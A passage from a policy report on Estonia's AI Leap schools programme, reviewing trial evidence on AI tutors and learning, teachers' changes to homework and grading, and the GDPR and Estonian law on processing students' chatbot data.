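Trials use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common scale. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), or spread, of the scores. Suppose the students in one group average 63 points on an exam, those in another average 60, and the standard deviation is 15. Then

effect size = (63 − 60) / 15 = 0.20 SD.

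If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of this size would move a student from the middle of the group to a place ahead of about 58 percent of it. Most attempts to improve education achieve less. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a review of 747 randomised trials in which the median effect was 0.10 SD. Structured human tutoring raises scores by 0.29 SD on average. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 experiments on AI and learning and found an average effect of 0.19 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29.

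It also matters whose scores researchers compare. In an intention-to-treat analysis, they compare everyone who was offered a tool with everyone who was not, including students who were offered it and never used it. Dropping the non-users would spoil the comparison, because the researchers would then be setting the keener half of one group against the whole of the other. The drawback is that non-users pull the average down. If the Estonian app raised the scores of its monthly users by 0.20 SD and did nothing for anyone else, the average effect on all invited students would be

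0.29 × 0.20 ≈ 0.06 SD,

because 29 percent of them used it in May. A small intention-to-treat effect can therefore come from a good tool that few students open or from a poor one that everybody uses.

### Trials against other ways of studying

OpenAI's trial of study mode tested the technology most similar to the Estonian app. It randomly assigned more than 300 college students preparing for neuroscience and microeconomics exams to three groups. Two groups used variants of study mode, switching variants between subjects. The control group used ordinary online sources, such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Study sessions nominally lasted 40 minutes.

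In microeconomics, students who were offered study mode scored about 15 percent higher than the control group, so if the control group had averaged 60 points, they would have averaged about 69. In neuroscience they scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI says that technical problems and a slow introduction cut into some students' study time, which may explain part of the weaker result. The subject may also matter, because microeconomics has many problems that students can work through in steps, while a neuroscience exam may depend more on remembering facts.

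Both analyses are intention-to-treat, which is a strength. The main weakness for Estonia's purposes is that nobody in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so study mode may have helped because it asked questions or because it was a chatbot that could explain economics. OpenAI also published the results while it was still analysing the data, and gave the gain as a percentage, which is hard to compare with results from other trials.

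A longer trial in the United States showed only a small gain. The economist Philip Oreopoulos and his co-author Nina Low followed students in 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years, from 2024 to 2026. All the students were below the expected level in mathematics and had a daily support lesson. The treatment group used Khan Academy, a free website of lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The others kept using whatever their school already had, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

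The intention-to-treat effect was about 0.06 SD over the two years and 0.08 SD in the second year alone. Late enrolments and a change of testing system had made the first year unreliable. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, who had no part in the trial, prefers a higher figure of 0.14 SD, the gain among students who stayed in the support lessons for the whole second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he points out that about two in five students left the lessons during the study but were still counted in the intention-to-treat effect.

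The 0.14 is useful, but it should not replace the 0.06. Students left the lessons because they had improved, so the software may have influenced who stayed. Random assignment therefore no longer ensures that the two groups are alike when researchers count only the students who stayed. The bias could even work against Khan Academy, as Khan suggests, if its best learners left.

Neither number is much evidence of how well the AI tutor, Khanmigo, works, because students seldom used it. Most of the gain probably came from the exercises. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the low use to students' reluctance to ask for help and to a design that offered help only when they asked. Khan Academy has since built Khanmigo into the exercises so that students no longer have to open it separately. The Estonian foundation could learn more from this than from the effect size, because its app also helps only when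 a student opens it.

New trials are appearing quickly. The SCALE Initiative's *Impact*, a list of randomised trials of AI, had 172 entries in December 2026. The first was a large trial in rural China by Yue Ma and colleagues. The total overstates the evidence on chatbot tutors because it includes trials of AI for lesson planning and for treating stress and depression.

### Guided chatbots against ordinary ones

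Nine in ten older Estonian students already use chatbots, so the most useful trials compare a guided chatbot with an ordinary one. In the best-known trial, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high school students GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to practise mathematics. Some students got a plain version, and others got a guided version instructed to withhold the solution and offer hints that teachers had prepared. Contractor and Reyes report that on a later test without any chatbot, students who had practised with the guided version scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those who had used the plain one.

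A third group in the Turkish trial practised without a chatbot. Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that, compared with this group, students scored 48 percent higher during practice with the plain version and 127 percent higher with the version that had safeguards. On the later test, students who had used the plain version did 17 percent worse than those who had practised without a chatbot, while students who had used the version with safeguards did about as well. The safeguards prevented harm, but almost none of the improvement during practice remained when students worked alone.

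This result is the best support for AI Leap, because a guided version could be much better for Estonian students who would otherwise use ordinary ChatGPT the way the Turkish students did. But students who would otherwise do the exercises themselves might gain nothing from it.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish one, in which researchers gave learners the same AI tool but steered them to use it in different ways.

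| How the researchers steered learners | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|
| A prompt that withheld answers (Turkey) | 0.18 SD higher |
| Written guidance on using AI | 0.22 SD higher |
| A structured sequence of prompts | 0.78 SD higher |
| A requirement to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 SD higher |
| A tutor that gave support in steps | No clear difference from ChatGPT |
| Written guidance, in a separate trial | No gain in exam scores |

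Four of the six experiments found a gain. The gain of 0.78 is so far above the others, and above human tutoring, that other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone bases plans on it. The Turkish trial and the experiment with the step-by-step tutor are the most relevant to the Estonian app, because both changed how the chatbot itself behaved. Only one of them found a gain over the ordinary chatbot. The note-taking experiment is also relevant because its participants were secondary school students. Its gain of 0.13 to 0.14 SD came from asking them to take notes, which any teacher can do without new software.

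In the trial in the last row, the guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores did not rise. Anyone who looked only at the conversations would have called the guidance a success. The Estonian researchers could make the same mistake if they relied on the automatic scoring in OpenAI's suite.

### What ordinary ChatGPT can do

AI Leap's case rests on the assumption that ordinary chatbots often get in the way of learning. Contractor and Reyes tested one and found that, on average, it helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly selected which students could use AI. All the students then took a test without help, and another a week later.

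Students who could use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, though that estimate is less certain. Students in the AI group broke the rules more often on the first test, which may explain part of their gain (about a fifth, by the study's estimate). Nobody broke the rules on the second test.

Most students who used AI used it in a way AI Leap would approve of. Contractor and Reyes read their conversations and found that 61 percent worked with the chatbot, mainly by asking it to explain things, while 9 percent had it do the work and 27 percent did both. The students who had it do the work handed in much better essays than the control group, but their advantage was gone when they wrote without AI a week later. This closely fits the theory behind the Estonian app, but the evidence is weak because 9 percent of the AI users in this trial is only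 about seven people, and they chose how to use it.

The setting also made students more likely to use the chatbot well. They had put their phones away, their test results affected their pay, and they could not leave early, so they had little to gain from finishing fast. By contrast, a 16-year-old with an essay due tomorrow can stop working as soon as ChatGPT has written it.

According to Contractor and Reyes's summary, Strömberg and colleagues found that Chinese secondary students who used AI did worse in exams, but that the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI and spent as long on their homework as those without it scored just as well. Since younger Estonian students say they use AI mainly to save time, the learning app would need to reach those who finish fastest.

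### Surveys that cannot settle the question

Estonia has some evidence of its own, but it is much weaker than a trial. Marina Lepp and Joosep Kaimre of the University of Tartu surveyed 231 students in a programming course about how often they used AI tools and why. They then compared frequency of use with course results using a rank correlation, which measures whether students who rank higher on one tend to rank higher or lower on the other. Research in Estonia's *Frequent use of artificial intelligence may hinder students' academic performance* reports that students who used chatbots more often tended to have lower results.

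The survey can't show that the chatbots were to blame, though the headline suggests they were. Students who don't understand loops have more reason to ask for help, so weak results may lead to frequent use. The article mentions this explanation. Both could be true if struggling students turn to a chatbot and then learn even less because it fixes their code for them. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to randomly assign who gets the chatbot, as Bastani and colleagues did.

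The PISA tests have the same problem. Students who said they used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science than those who did not, or roughly 0.2 SD. Andreas Schleicher of the OECD, which runs PISA, cautions that this does not mean AI caused the gap. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026), which draws on answers from 760,000 students, reports that scores were lower where a chatbot had written the essay, except where lessons had taught students to check its work. This is encouraging for a programme that trains teachers. But schools that teach students to check AI's work may be better in other ways too, and a sample of 760,000 is as open to that bias as a sample of 231.

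### What carries over to Estonia

The trials give good reason to think that how students use a chatbot affects what they learn. Several research teams, working with different tools and age groups, found that students learned more when they kept doing the thinking themselves. The learning app follows the same principle. If students use it for work they would otherwise have given to ChatGPT, a reasonable guess is that their scores on later tests would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

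Outside a trial, students may not keep using a chatbot that holds back answers. Researchers usually decide which chatbot a student gets, at least for the length of a session, but an Estonian student who dislikes the app's questions can open ordinary ChatGPT in another window and lose any benefit of the school version. Students may also ignore the app without switching to another chatbot, as the Tennessee students did with Khanmigo.

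Most of the trials were also too short to test AI Leap's main goal, which is for students to develop better learning habits in general and use them with other chatbots and eventually at work. A test one week after a 35-minute session can measure what a student remembers about gene editing, but not whether those habits have formed. That could take years and might not show up in an ordinary exam. The trials could underestimate the app's benefits if the habits last, or overestimate them if students tire of its questions once the novelty wears off.

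Strong students may gain more from a guided chatbot than weak ones, which would work against AI Leap's aim of narrowing the gap between them. The Tennessee trial cannot show whether this happens, because all its students were behind in mathematics, so the Estonian researchers should report results for strong and weak students separately. They should also report results by school subject, since OpenAI's own trial found a clear gain in one subject and none in another. Results from trials in English may also not hold for students using the chatbot in Estonian.

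Even a useful app may have an average effect too small to detect if only three in ten students use it. If the researchers could randomly give the app to half of 9,000 students, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.06 SD, the size of the diluted effect calculated above. Adjusting for earlier grades would raise that chance, but assigning whole schools rather than individual students would greatly lower it, because students at the same school tend to resemble one another. If the researchers report no effect in 2027/28, they will need to show whether students used the app and learned nothing extra or hardly used it.

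## What changes for teachers, homework and grading

AI Leap's leaders expect little from the learning app unless teaching changes too. In Õpetajate Leht, programme head Piret Oppi argues that schools too often teach students to produce a correct result, which a chatbot can now do for them. A teacher who grades only the result can't tell whether the student understood the problem, compared solutions or noticed mistakes. Oppi wants teachers to also see students' questions, reasons and corrections, which requires different assignments, feedback and grading. Sceptics fear that this will give teachers more work, fail to stop cheating and weaken the bond between teachers and students.

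### Accounts, training and learning circles

Teachers had premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts about five months before their students got the app. Visak's plan for the first year began with training in August 2025, followed by seminars for the leaders of learning circles, workshops in schools, monthly webinars and a course on Moodle, an online learning platform. The foundation also planned guides for individual subjects. In TALIS, a 2024 international survey that Kivi cites, 78 percent of Estonian respondents named a lack of knowledge and skills as an obstacle to using AI.

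General training can show teachers what a chatbot does, but they still have to work out which of their own assignments no longer make sense. The learning circles are meant to help them do this. A literature teacher might bring an essay assignment that ChatGPT can complete, try a new version with one class, and tell colleagues a month later how it went. Visak told Õpetajate Leht that, according to research, such circles are where a programme can really influence a school's culture.

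By May 2026, 3,895 of the 5,174 invited teachers (75.3 percent) had opened a ChatGPT account, according to TI-Hüpe. That month, 2,113 of them used it, or 54 percent of account holders and 41 percent of those invited. The foundation narrowly missed its targets of 80 percent of invited teachers opening accounts and 60 percent of account holders using them monthly. Teachers came much closer to the targets than students did, though they had also had several more months to get started.

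In the foundation's spring survey, more than 90 percent of teachers said they had used AI at work. (Oppi gives 95 percent and "nearly 800" respondents, while the slides give 880.) This is compatible with the 41 percent figure because the survey covered every AI tool and wasn't limited to one month. A third of respondents also used Gemini. Teachers with no interest in AI were probably also less likely to answer.

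### What teachers say they have changed

The foundation surveyed teachers twice: 1,117 responded in November and December 2025, and 880 in April and May 2026.

| What teachers reported | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed homework because of AI | 66% | 71% | 5 points |
| Directed students to AI apps | 64% | 68% | 4 points |
| Changed how they give feedback | 43% | 48% | 5 points |
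| Changed their grading system | 29% | 31% | 2 points |

The high starting figures are more informative than the small increases. Two-thirds of the teachers had already changed homework before the app's national launch in January 2026, so most of this change was a response to ordinary chatbots, perhaps encouraged by the autumn training. Without a survey from before August 2025, it is impossible to tell how much the training contributed.

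The increases themselves are barely large enough to rule out chance. If both surveys had been random samples, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference in homework would be

1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 1,117 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 880) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 points either way. The margins for the other rows are almost the same. The increases in homework and feedback are just above that, while the 2-point difference in grading could easily be due to chance.

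A change in who answered could also explain the increases. In autumn, about 737 respondents had changed their homework and 380 had not. If the second survey went to the same people, but 15 percent of those who had changed homework and 33 percent of the others did not respond, the share who had changed it would rise from 66 to 71 percent without any more teachers changing it. The foundation could settle this by publishing results for the teachers who answered both times.

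"Changed homework" can also mean anything from rewording one exercise to abandoning homework. The surveys are good evidence that most of the teachers who responded had reacted to AI in some way, but they don't show whether the new assignments were better.

### Copying in mathematics

For her thesis, Kivi interviewed seven upper secondary mathematics teachers between 23 March and 24 April 2026. Their experience ranged from half a year to 36 years, and they came from six of the programme's seven regions, with nobody from Tallinn. They volunteered, so they may have been more interested in AI than most of their colleagues.

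Even so, the teachers had hardly used the app in their lessons, though some had told students to use it. One teacher said whole classes refused to use it. At another's school, students still had no access. The principal had eventually signed the contract, but the teacher did not know what was still causing the delay. The teachers had not worked out how to build any kind of AI into their mathematics lessons. One let students look for hints on their phones when she couldn't get round to everyone, while another left AI for students to use only at home.

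The teachers had much more to say about cheating with ordinary chatbots. Students who once sneaked a look at a formula now photographed the exercise and copied the whole solution, often without reading it. Sometimes teachers could tell from the method. One mentioned a solution from Claude that used L'Hôpital's rule, which Estonian students don't learn in upper secondary school. A student who hands in such a solution may have the right answer but be unable to explain it.

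One of the seven teachers in Kivi's sample no longer saw any point in setting homework, because students copied it from friends or phones. This teacher relied on tests in class to find out what students knew, and also asked them to solve a problem again on the spot. The sample is far too small to show how common these reactions are, but it shows that a teacher can "change homework" by no longer trusting it as evidence of what students know.

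### One homework task, redesigned

One of Kivi's teachers described a more constructive change. Students used to get an equation to solve, whereas now they first have to set it up from a text. The exercise below follows that pattern, with invented prices. The old version might have been:

Solve 30 + 0.5x = 10 + 0.7x.

To solve 30 + 0.5x = 10 + 0.7x, the student subtracts 10 and 0.5x from both sides, gets 20 = 0.2x, and finds that x = 100. In the new version of the problem, a school newspaper has to choose between two printers. One charges €30 plus €0.50 a copy, and the other charges €10 plus €0.70 a copy. The student has to find how many copies would cost the same at both printers, and which printer is cheaper for 120 copies. The equation is the same, but now the student has to form it from the prices and understand what 100 means. For 120 copies, the first printer is cheaper, at €90 compared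 with €94.

This is a better exercise, but it doesn't prevent cheating, since a current chatbot can set up the equation as easily as solve it. The teacher therefore needs to follow up in class. She might say that the second printer has dropped its €10 fee and ask, with phones away, which printer is now cheaper for 120 copies. The second printer's price falls to €84, so the answer changes. A student who understood the homework can work this out in a minute or two, while one who copied it will probably repeat yesterday's answer.

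Other subjects need different changes. The University of Tartu's advice to its lecturers, *TI kasutamise otsustuspuu*, warns against assignments that require only a list of facts or a general overview, and recommends tying questions to the course material. Instead of assigning a general essay on the Greek gods, a school teacher could ask students to compare two myths they had read in class and defend their choice against a classmate's objection.

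Kairit Tammets, who led a three-year project on thinking skills in six Estonian schools, suggests small changes, such as asking students to give a reason, choose a strategy or find a counterargument. But she found that teachers who knew their subject very well needed extra help to design exercises that make students think, according to Research in Estonia's *To change how students think, start with the teachers*.

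### Why grading has changed least

A teacher can rewrite an exercise in an evening, but checking each student's reasoning takes far longer. Questioning 25 students for two minutes each takes 50 minutes, which is more than a lesson. Software would save time, but one of Kivi's teachers objected that a student who makes one slip in an automatically marked test gets zero points. The teacher also wouldn't see how the student reached the answer, which matters most to her in mathematics.

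Grading also involves more people than homework does. Oppi argues that schools shouldn't leave each teacher to experiment with these changes alone, because they affect the whole school's idea of good learning. If one mathematics teacher grades explanations and another grades only answers, students in parallel classes will get different marks for the same work. Agreeing on new rules probably takes longer than the few months between the two surveys.

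Teachers whose grades already came from tests written in class may have had little to change, since AI made homework less useful to them without making the grades much less reliable. The 31 percent therefore doesn't mean that the other 69 percent had ignored the problem. The 11 teachers Luks interviewed at five schools either adapted their teaching to AI or tried to keep it out of the classroom. She writes in Õpetajate Leht that they also acknowledged that existing forms of assessment may no longer work well when every student has an ordinary chatbot.

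### Whether AI saves teachers time

Teachers in the foundation's survey estimated that AI saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week. Martin Saar, a chemistry teacher at two Tallinn schools, teaches more than thirty lessons a week, according to Eesti Elu's *How Estonia is Integrating AI Into Its Classrooms, from a Teacher’s Perspective* (2025). For someone with his timetable, 1.8 hours comes to less than four minutes a lesson, which is welcome but not enough for many individual conversations with students. It's unclear whether teachers subtracted the time they spent learning to use the tools and correcting the results.

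Kivi's interviews suggest that teachers' experiences vary widely around the average. A new teacher who had no materials of her own saved time by creating them with AI's help. Others used it to write a second, equally difficult version of a test. But one teacher spent a long time looking for errors whenever a chatbot's answer differed from her own, and another now had to watch students more closely during lessons.

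The tools may since have become more useful. In December 2026, Õpetajate Leht reported that teachers found materials from paid AI tools needed only quick editing. Carita Hommik, a mathematics teacher in Tartu, uses Claude to find extra problems, with solutions, for students who are far ahead of the class. Merlis Pajustik, who teaches physics and chemistry in Vastseliina, made a simulation of lenses so that 8th graders could prepare for a quiz at home. She still adjusts what ChatGPT gives her and doesn't think a single prompt is enough to get ideal material. Pajustik had done well in an AI Leap contest for teachers' ideas, so her experience is hardly typical, but the contest lets other teachers reuse such work.

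All these examples concern preparation, which Luks also found was teachers' main use of AI. Teachers may spend the time this saves on checking whether students did their own work.

### Schools where the circles did not take hold

By the end of the first year, 67 percent of schools had successfully started learning circles on AI, according to one of the foundation's slides. According to another, 67 percent had learning circles of any kind, and 83 percent of those schools had circles on AI, which would be only about 56 percent of all schools. Out of 154 schools, the two figures amount to about 103 and 86. Either way, at least a third of schools lacked the part of the programme that was supposed to help teachers change their lessons together.

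Visak admits that the circles did not go as hoped in some upper secondary schools, and thinks they succeed when the school's management supports them. Kivi's interviews suggest another cause, since two of the teachers were made leaders without understanding what the role involved. One had assumed the training would be online, with videos explaining the tools. At one school, only teachers who had expressed an interest had access to the AI tools, so the circle mainly reached people who were already interested.

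Saar doubted the idea itself. In September 2025, he said that asking teachers to train one another sounded a bit like telling them "you do it". He wanted advice from someone who had taught with AI and measured its effect on learning, because he had no time to test everything himself. A circle can spread a good idea only if someone brings one. Kivi's teachers also wanted examples from mathematics, and one said she couldn't use what English teachers did. The foundation was preparing materials for individual subjects, but many teachers would have needed them in the first months, when they were forming their opinion of the programme.

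Luks saw the widest gap between schools whose leaders had adopted AI early and schools that had hardly dealt with it. Õpetajate Leht's *Õppejõu pilgu läbi* (2026) describes similar differences that autumn. Some schools had paid accounts, while others had not decided which tools teachers could use. A tool that was free in spring might cost money by autumn. A national programme can make access to ChatGPT more equal, but each school still has to agree on how to use it.

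For the second year, the foundation plans support for school leaders and deeper training for advanced teachers. The deeper training should help teachers who found the first session too basic. One of Kivi's teachers said that after that session, which was more or less compulsory, half of her colleagues said they had already known everything in it.

### Integrity, trust and change fatigue

Three of the 12 risks in AI Leap's overview of the ethics assessment relate to these changes: damage to academic integrity, weaker bonds between teachers and students, and change fatigue among teachers.

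Kivi's evidence on cheating concerns ordinary chatbots more than the app. A student who wants to copy a solution has little use for an app that asks questions first. The programme could still make the line between help and cheating harder to see, because teachers now send students to AI for some tasks and forbid it for others. School-wide rules, which Kivi recommends, would help more than changing the app.

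Suspicion may harm teachers' relationships with students as much as the app does. A teacher who has to ask "Did you do this yourself?" treats honest students as suspects too. One teacher in Kivi's thesis found it sad to mark tests and give feedback on answers that came from AI. The thesis recommends more oral assessment and more feedback on how students work. Both would let teachers check what students know by talking with them about the subject, but both take time.

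Change fatigue is the hardest of the three to reduce with the measures the foundation has chosen, because the training, subject materials and learning circles all require time from teachers who are already tired. One of Kivi's teachers said the Moodle course had far too much material for the time she had. Another tried the programme's ready-made lessons only after a reminder. School leaders could relieve teachers of other duties in return, but the foundation cannot.

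Some teachers also wonder how long the effort will last. One pointed out that AI Leap is a three-year project and asked what would happen afterwards, when everyone had got used to it. The foundation plans to keep what works, but teachers have to decide now whether to rebuild their assignments around tools they may later lose.

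## The legal basis for using students' data

Students waited from September 2025 to late January 2026 for the learning app, mainly because schools had no legal basis for processing students' personal data through an AI application. Riin Saadjärv, the education ministry's head of education technology, told ERR News that officials were working on a new provision in the law on schools.

Parliament's Culture Committee did not discuss AI and students' data until 16 September, about two weeks after the planned launch, according to the explanatory memorandum to the bill that settled the legal basis for using the data (Riigikogu, *Seletuskiri põhikooli- ja gümnaasiumiseaduse ning kutseõppeasutuse seaduse muutmise seadus*, 2025).

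### Why consent was not enough

Personal data is any information that relates to an identifiable person. In September 2025, the Data Protection Inspectorate (Andmekaitse Inspektsioon, 2025) sent schools a circular reminding them that this includes photos in which a child is recognisable. The inspectorate also told schools to check for a legal basis and assess the effects on privacy before using AI in teaching.

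A legal basis is a reason the law accepts for using personal data. The GDPR lists six, including consent, a contract and a task in the public interest, and an organisation needs at least one. This rule covers collecting, storing and deleting data as well as reading it, so a school that creates a chatbot account for a student needs a legal basis even before the student uses it.

Students' consent to the use of their data counts only if they can freely refuse. Mirjam Reinthal, the ministry's data protection specialist, told the Culture Committee on 4 November 2025 that consent is not valid under the GDPR when one side clearly has more power, according to minutes from the Riigikogu. The committee's chair, Liina Kersna, objected that students and teachers should be partners. Kairi Kaldoja, a deputy secretary general at the ministry, replied that teachers still influence students' progress through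 their assessments. For example, if a literature teacher builds a lesson around the app and asks who objects, a student who needs a good grade from her may well keep quiet.

Schools could rely instead on their public task, which is to provide education. But a law must then set out the purpose of the processing and the kinds of data involved. The existing act listed documents that schools had to keep, such as class registers, and let the minister specify their contents. It did not cover conversations with a chatbot. The Riigikogu memorandum points out that Estonia's constitution also requires any interference with privacy to have a basis in law.

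Because the school relies on a public task, it does not need permission from students or their parents. By the time a student decides whether to open her account, the school may already have passed on her name and email address to get her an invitation. The GDPR lets her object to this kind of processing, but the school can override her objection if it has compelling reasons.

### A clause in a bill about teachers' careers

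The government introduced bill 653 SE on 19 May 2025 to require regular appraisals of school heads and create a four-step career model for teachers. The bill contained nothing about AI when its first reading ended in June. The ministry proposed the AI clause later because the Inspectorate had pointed out that schools lacked a legal basis for using students' data. The committee also considered rules for email accounts and other digital tools, but decided these needed more preparation.

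The act had another gap besides AI. In a letter of 6 October 2025, apparently about a separate draft, the justice ministry (Justiits- ja Digiministeerium, 2025) criticised the provisions on extra support for students as unclear about which personal data schools process for this purpose, and where.

The Inspectorate's main objection to the AI clause concerned what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as health, religion and political views. According to minutes of the committee's 23 September meeting, published by the Riigikogu (2025), Kersna recalled that the Inspectorate had said a week earlier that schools must not collect such data. Inspectorate lawyer Irina Meldjuk said that by the 23rd the officials had agreed to allow it for teaching. A ban would have been hard to reconcile with using a chatbot, since nobody can stop a student from typing that she is ill. The final clause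 goes further than the agreement Meldjuk described, because it also covers sensitive information unrelated to schoolwork.

The justice ministry wanted a law that would work for every AI application in schools. Its adviser Kristel Niidas said an earlier draft had banned profiling, the automated analysis of a person's abilities or behaviour, but the ban would have prevented apps from adapting exercises to each student. Her colleague Henrik Trasberg, who later helped to assess AI Leap's risks, wanted schools to keep access to students' data in some cases. In September, Niidas said the minister could, for example, limit that access by regulation. The text became stricter as the committee worked on it, and by November the clause itself included a limit.

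The committee accepted the clause on 4 November, but the rest of the bill, including the disputed career model, held it up until the Riigikogu passed the whole bill on 17 December 2025. The official gazette published the law on 7 January 2026, and the clause took effect the next day, about three weeks before the national launch.

The trial with about 900 students had already ended by then, and the memorandum does not explain the legal basis for it. The organisers may have relied on volunteers' consent, which is easier to defend in a small trial than in a national programme but raises the same problem of unequal power.

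### What the law permits

The clause is section 20¹ of Riigikogu's *Basic Schools and Upper Secondary Schools Act* (2010). To use an AI application in teaching, "the school has the right to process the personal data of the student". The section then lists three kinds of data:

- general data, such as the student's name, personal identification code and contact details
- whatever she enters in order to complete the curriculum
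- anything else she enters while using the application

The second and third kinds may include sensitive information. The memorandum's example is a health lesson in which students analyse their own height and weight, and one of them decides to use the AI application for the task.

The law sets two conditions for the third kind of data. The application must let the student delete it and "must not allow the representative of the school to access" it. If an application cannot separate private entries from schoolwork, both conditions apply to everything the student has entered. Reinthal told the committee that AI Leap's app cannot separate the two, so its users must be able to delete all their entries and the school must not have access to any of them.

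Margit Sutrop, the ethics professor then on the committee, asked whether a teacher could have access if the student or her representative agreed. Reinthal answered that consent could not provide the legal basis here either. The school therefore cannot use a consent form to get around the ban, though a student can still show a teacher her screen.

Sutrop also pointed out that teachers already see students' political and religious views in their essays. But a student knows her teacher will read her essay and can leave things out. She may write to a chatbot more freely, particularly if she uses it as a diary.

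Kersna complained that teachers would be unable to follow a student's progress through the app, which ruled out personal learning paths. That is true of the current app, but the law would let teachers see schoolwork in an app that kept it separate. A mathematics program with fixed exercises could probably keep schoolwork separate more easily than a chatbot could.

Restricting the use of students' data to teaching also limits what schools can do about students' mental health. Reinthal called the clause conservative and said it did not provide for using AI to support mental health. Sutrop wanted a broader purpose, because students' mental state affects how well they learn. Under the law as passed, a school cannot read a distressed student's conversation to see whether the student needs help.

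The minister may add safeguards by regulation, such as a shorter storage period, but only parliament can give schools wider powers. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions, so a school cannot leave a student's grade entirely to an AI application unless a specific law allows it.

The memorandum describes the AI clause as an addition only to the act on basic and upper secondary schools. Vocational schools come under a separate act, so they would have needed a similar clause when they joined AI Leap in autumn 2026. Reinthal had told the committee that the ministry planned to send parliament wider rules on digital tools by the end of February 2026, and these may have provided one. Basic schools already have a legal basis for using AI with their students, although those students do not yet have the app.

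### What happens to one student's chat

If a 10th grader asks the app in February 2026 for help with an essay on the Greek gods, and then mentions that she has been having panic attacks, the conversation contains both schoolwork and health data. Three organisations have a role in handling this data. Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and a processor is one that handles data on a controller's behalf.

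| Organisation | Role, as Reinthal described it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| School | Controller | Gives the student access and answers for the use of her data, but may not read the chat |
| AI Leap Foundation | Processor for the school | Signs one contract with the school and another with OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Processor for the foundation | Runs the chatbot and handles the text |

OpenAI may use the text to provide the service, including producing replies and storing the conversation so that the student can return to it. As a processor, it has to follow instructions passed down from the school. Reinthal told the committee that the contract states where the data is stored, and that the school has to make sure the location offers adequate legal protection.

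The school is responsible for students' conversations even though it is forbidden to read them, because a data controller's responsibility comes from deciding how to use the data. Reinthal argued that the school makes this decision when it chooses an application for teaching.

That argument is only partly convincing for AI Leap. A school can decide whether to join, but the foundation chose the supplier, helped design the app and negotiated with OpenAI. Niidas told the committee that the school would not always be the only controller. The foundation arguably shares that role, which would give it more direct responsibility towards students.

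The school may keep the data for up to three months after the student leaves. The official English translation reads "excluded from the school", which sounds like expulsion. Riigikogu's *Põhikooli- ja gümnaasiumiseadus* (2010), the Estonian original, uses a broader term for removal from the school's list of students, which also covers graduation and moving to another school. If the 10th grader graduates in June 2028, the school could keep her message about panic attacks until September 2028, more than two and a half years after she wrote it.

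That is the maximum retention period. Each school must set its own period in its data protection terms, and the GDPR forbids schools to keep data longer than the purpose requires. Students can also delete their conversations, though they have to know that they can and remember to do it.

These rules cover only applications that schools officially use for teaching. Kersna said the state does not regulate students' independent use of AI. A student who uses ordinary ChatGPT at home instead of the school app loses both the protection of this clause and the app's guidance.

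### The rule against training on chats

AI Leap has promised students that their conversations will not train the model. The law does not explicitly ban such training, but it allows schools to process the data only in order to use an AI application in teaching, and training the application is a different purpose. The Riigikogu memorandum states this directly and tells schools to keep the limit in mind when they sign contracts.

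The memorandum shows how the committee meant the law to work, but it is not law. Without the memorandum, a supplier could argue that training a model on students' data serves teaching because a better model would teach better. An explicit ban on such training in the act would have been clearer. The rule therefore depends heavily on the contracts, especially the one between the foundation and OpenAI.

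Sutrop asked in September whether schools or members of parliament could find out what that contract contained. Niidas confirmed that it existed but said it was not public because the foundation is a private legal entity. Sutrop replied that she still wanted to know how it protected students' privacy. The contract may strictly ban training, but the public has only the foundation's assurance of this.

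Anonymous data is harder to control because the GDPR does not apply once nobody can identify the person. Deleting names is often not enough to make a conversation anonymous. A student at a small school may mention her village, her choir and a teacher's illness, which together could identify her to anyone who knows the school. OpenAI would also need permission to anonymise the conversations, since that is itself a use of personal data.

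### The data for the research

The ban on training does not prevent research. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with an organisation's original purpose for collecting the data, an exception the memorandum mentions in a footnote. Researchers still need their own legal basis and suitable safeguards. At the September meeting, Reinthal said the law did not prevent the use of anonymous data, while Trasberg warned that a technology company's contracts could block research that the law allowed.

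The researchers in the Estonian study want to link students' chats to test results and questionnaires, which they could not do if the chats were anonymous. The draft consent form, for students aged 15 and over, therefore provides for pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each student's name. The GDPR still applies because anyone with the key can identify the students. Under the form, the researchers would destroy the personal data by the end of 2030.

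The study had a consent form, but the education ministry also asked the Inspectorate to approve processing study data without consent. In January 2026 the Inspectorate sent the request back for more information but did not refuse it. The ministry may have wanted to use existing records without consent while the researchers asked students to agree to the rest, or the form may have been an alternative in case the request failed.

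No final decision on the request is public. The foundation later put the number of students in the research at more than 9,000, which suggests, though only indirectly, that the researchers did ask for consent. If they had been approved to proceed without it, they could have included almost everyone who had used the app.

Consent is easier to defend as a legal basis for research than for schoolwork. A student can refuse to take part in a study and still use the app, and the university does not grade her. But she may feel less free to refuse if her own teacher hands out the form in class and waits for her to sign it.

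Researchers may also keep students' data much longer than the school does. If an 11th grader from the first year graduates in June 2027, the school must delete her data by September, but the researchers could keep their copy for another three years and three months. Deleting a conversation in the app may not remove a copy that researchers already have.

The ministry's record is a reason to check that the researchers meet the 2030 deadline. The Inspectorate had allowed the ministry to run earlier studies without consent, on the condition that it later confirm it had destroyed the data. In Andmekaitse Inspektsioon's *Nõudekiri* (2025), a demand letter of 22 December, the Inspectorate wrote that it had not received this confirmation. The ministry may have destroyed the data without reporting it, but the Inspectorate had no way to know.

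### Data breaches and schools' duties

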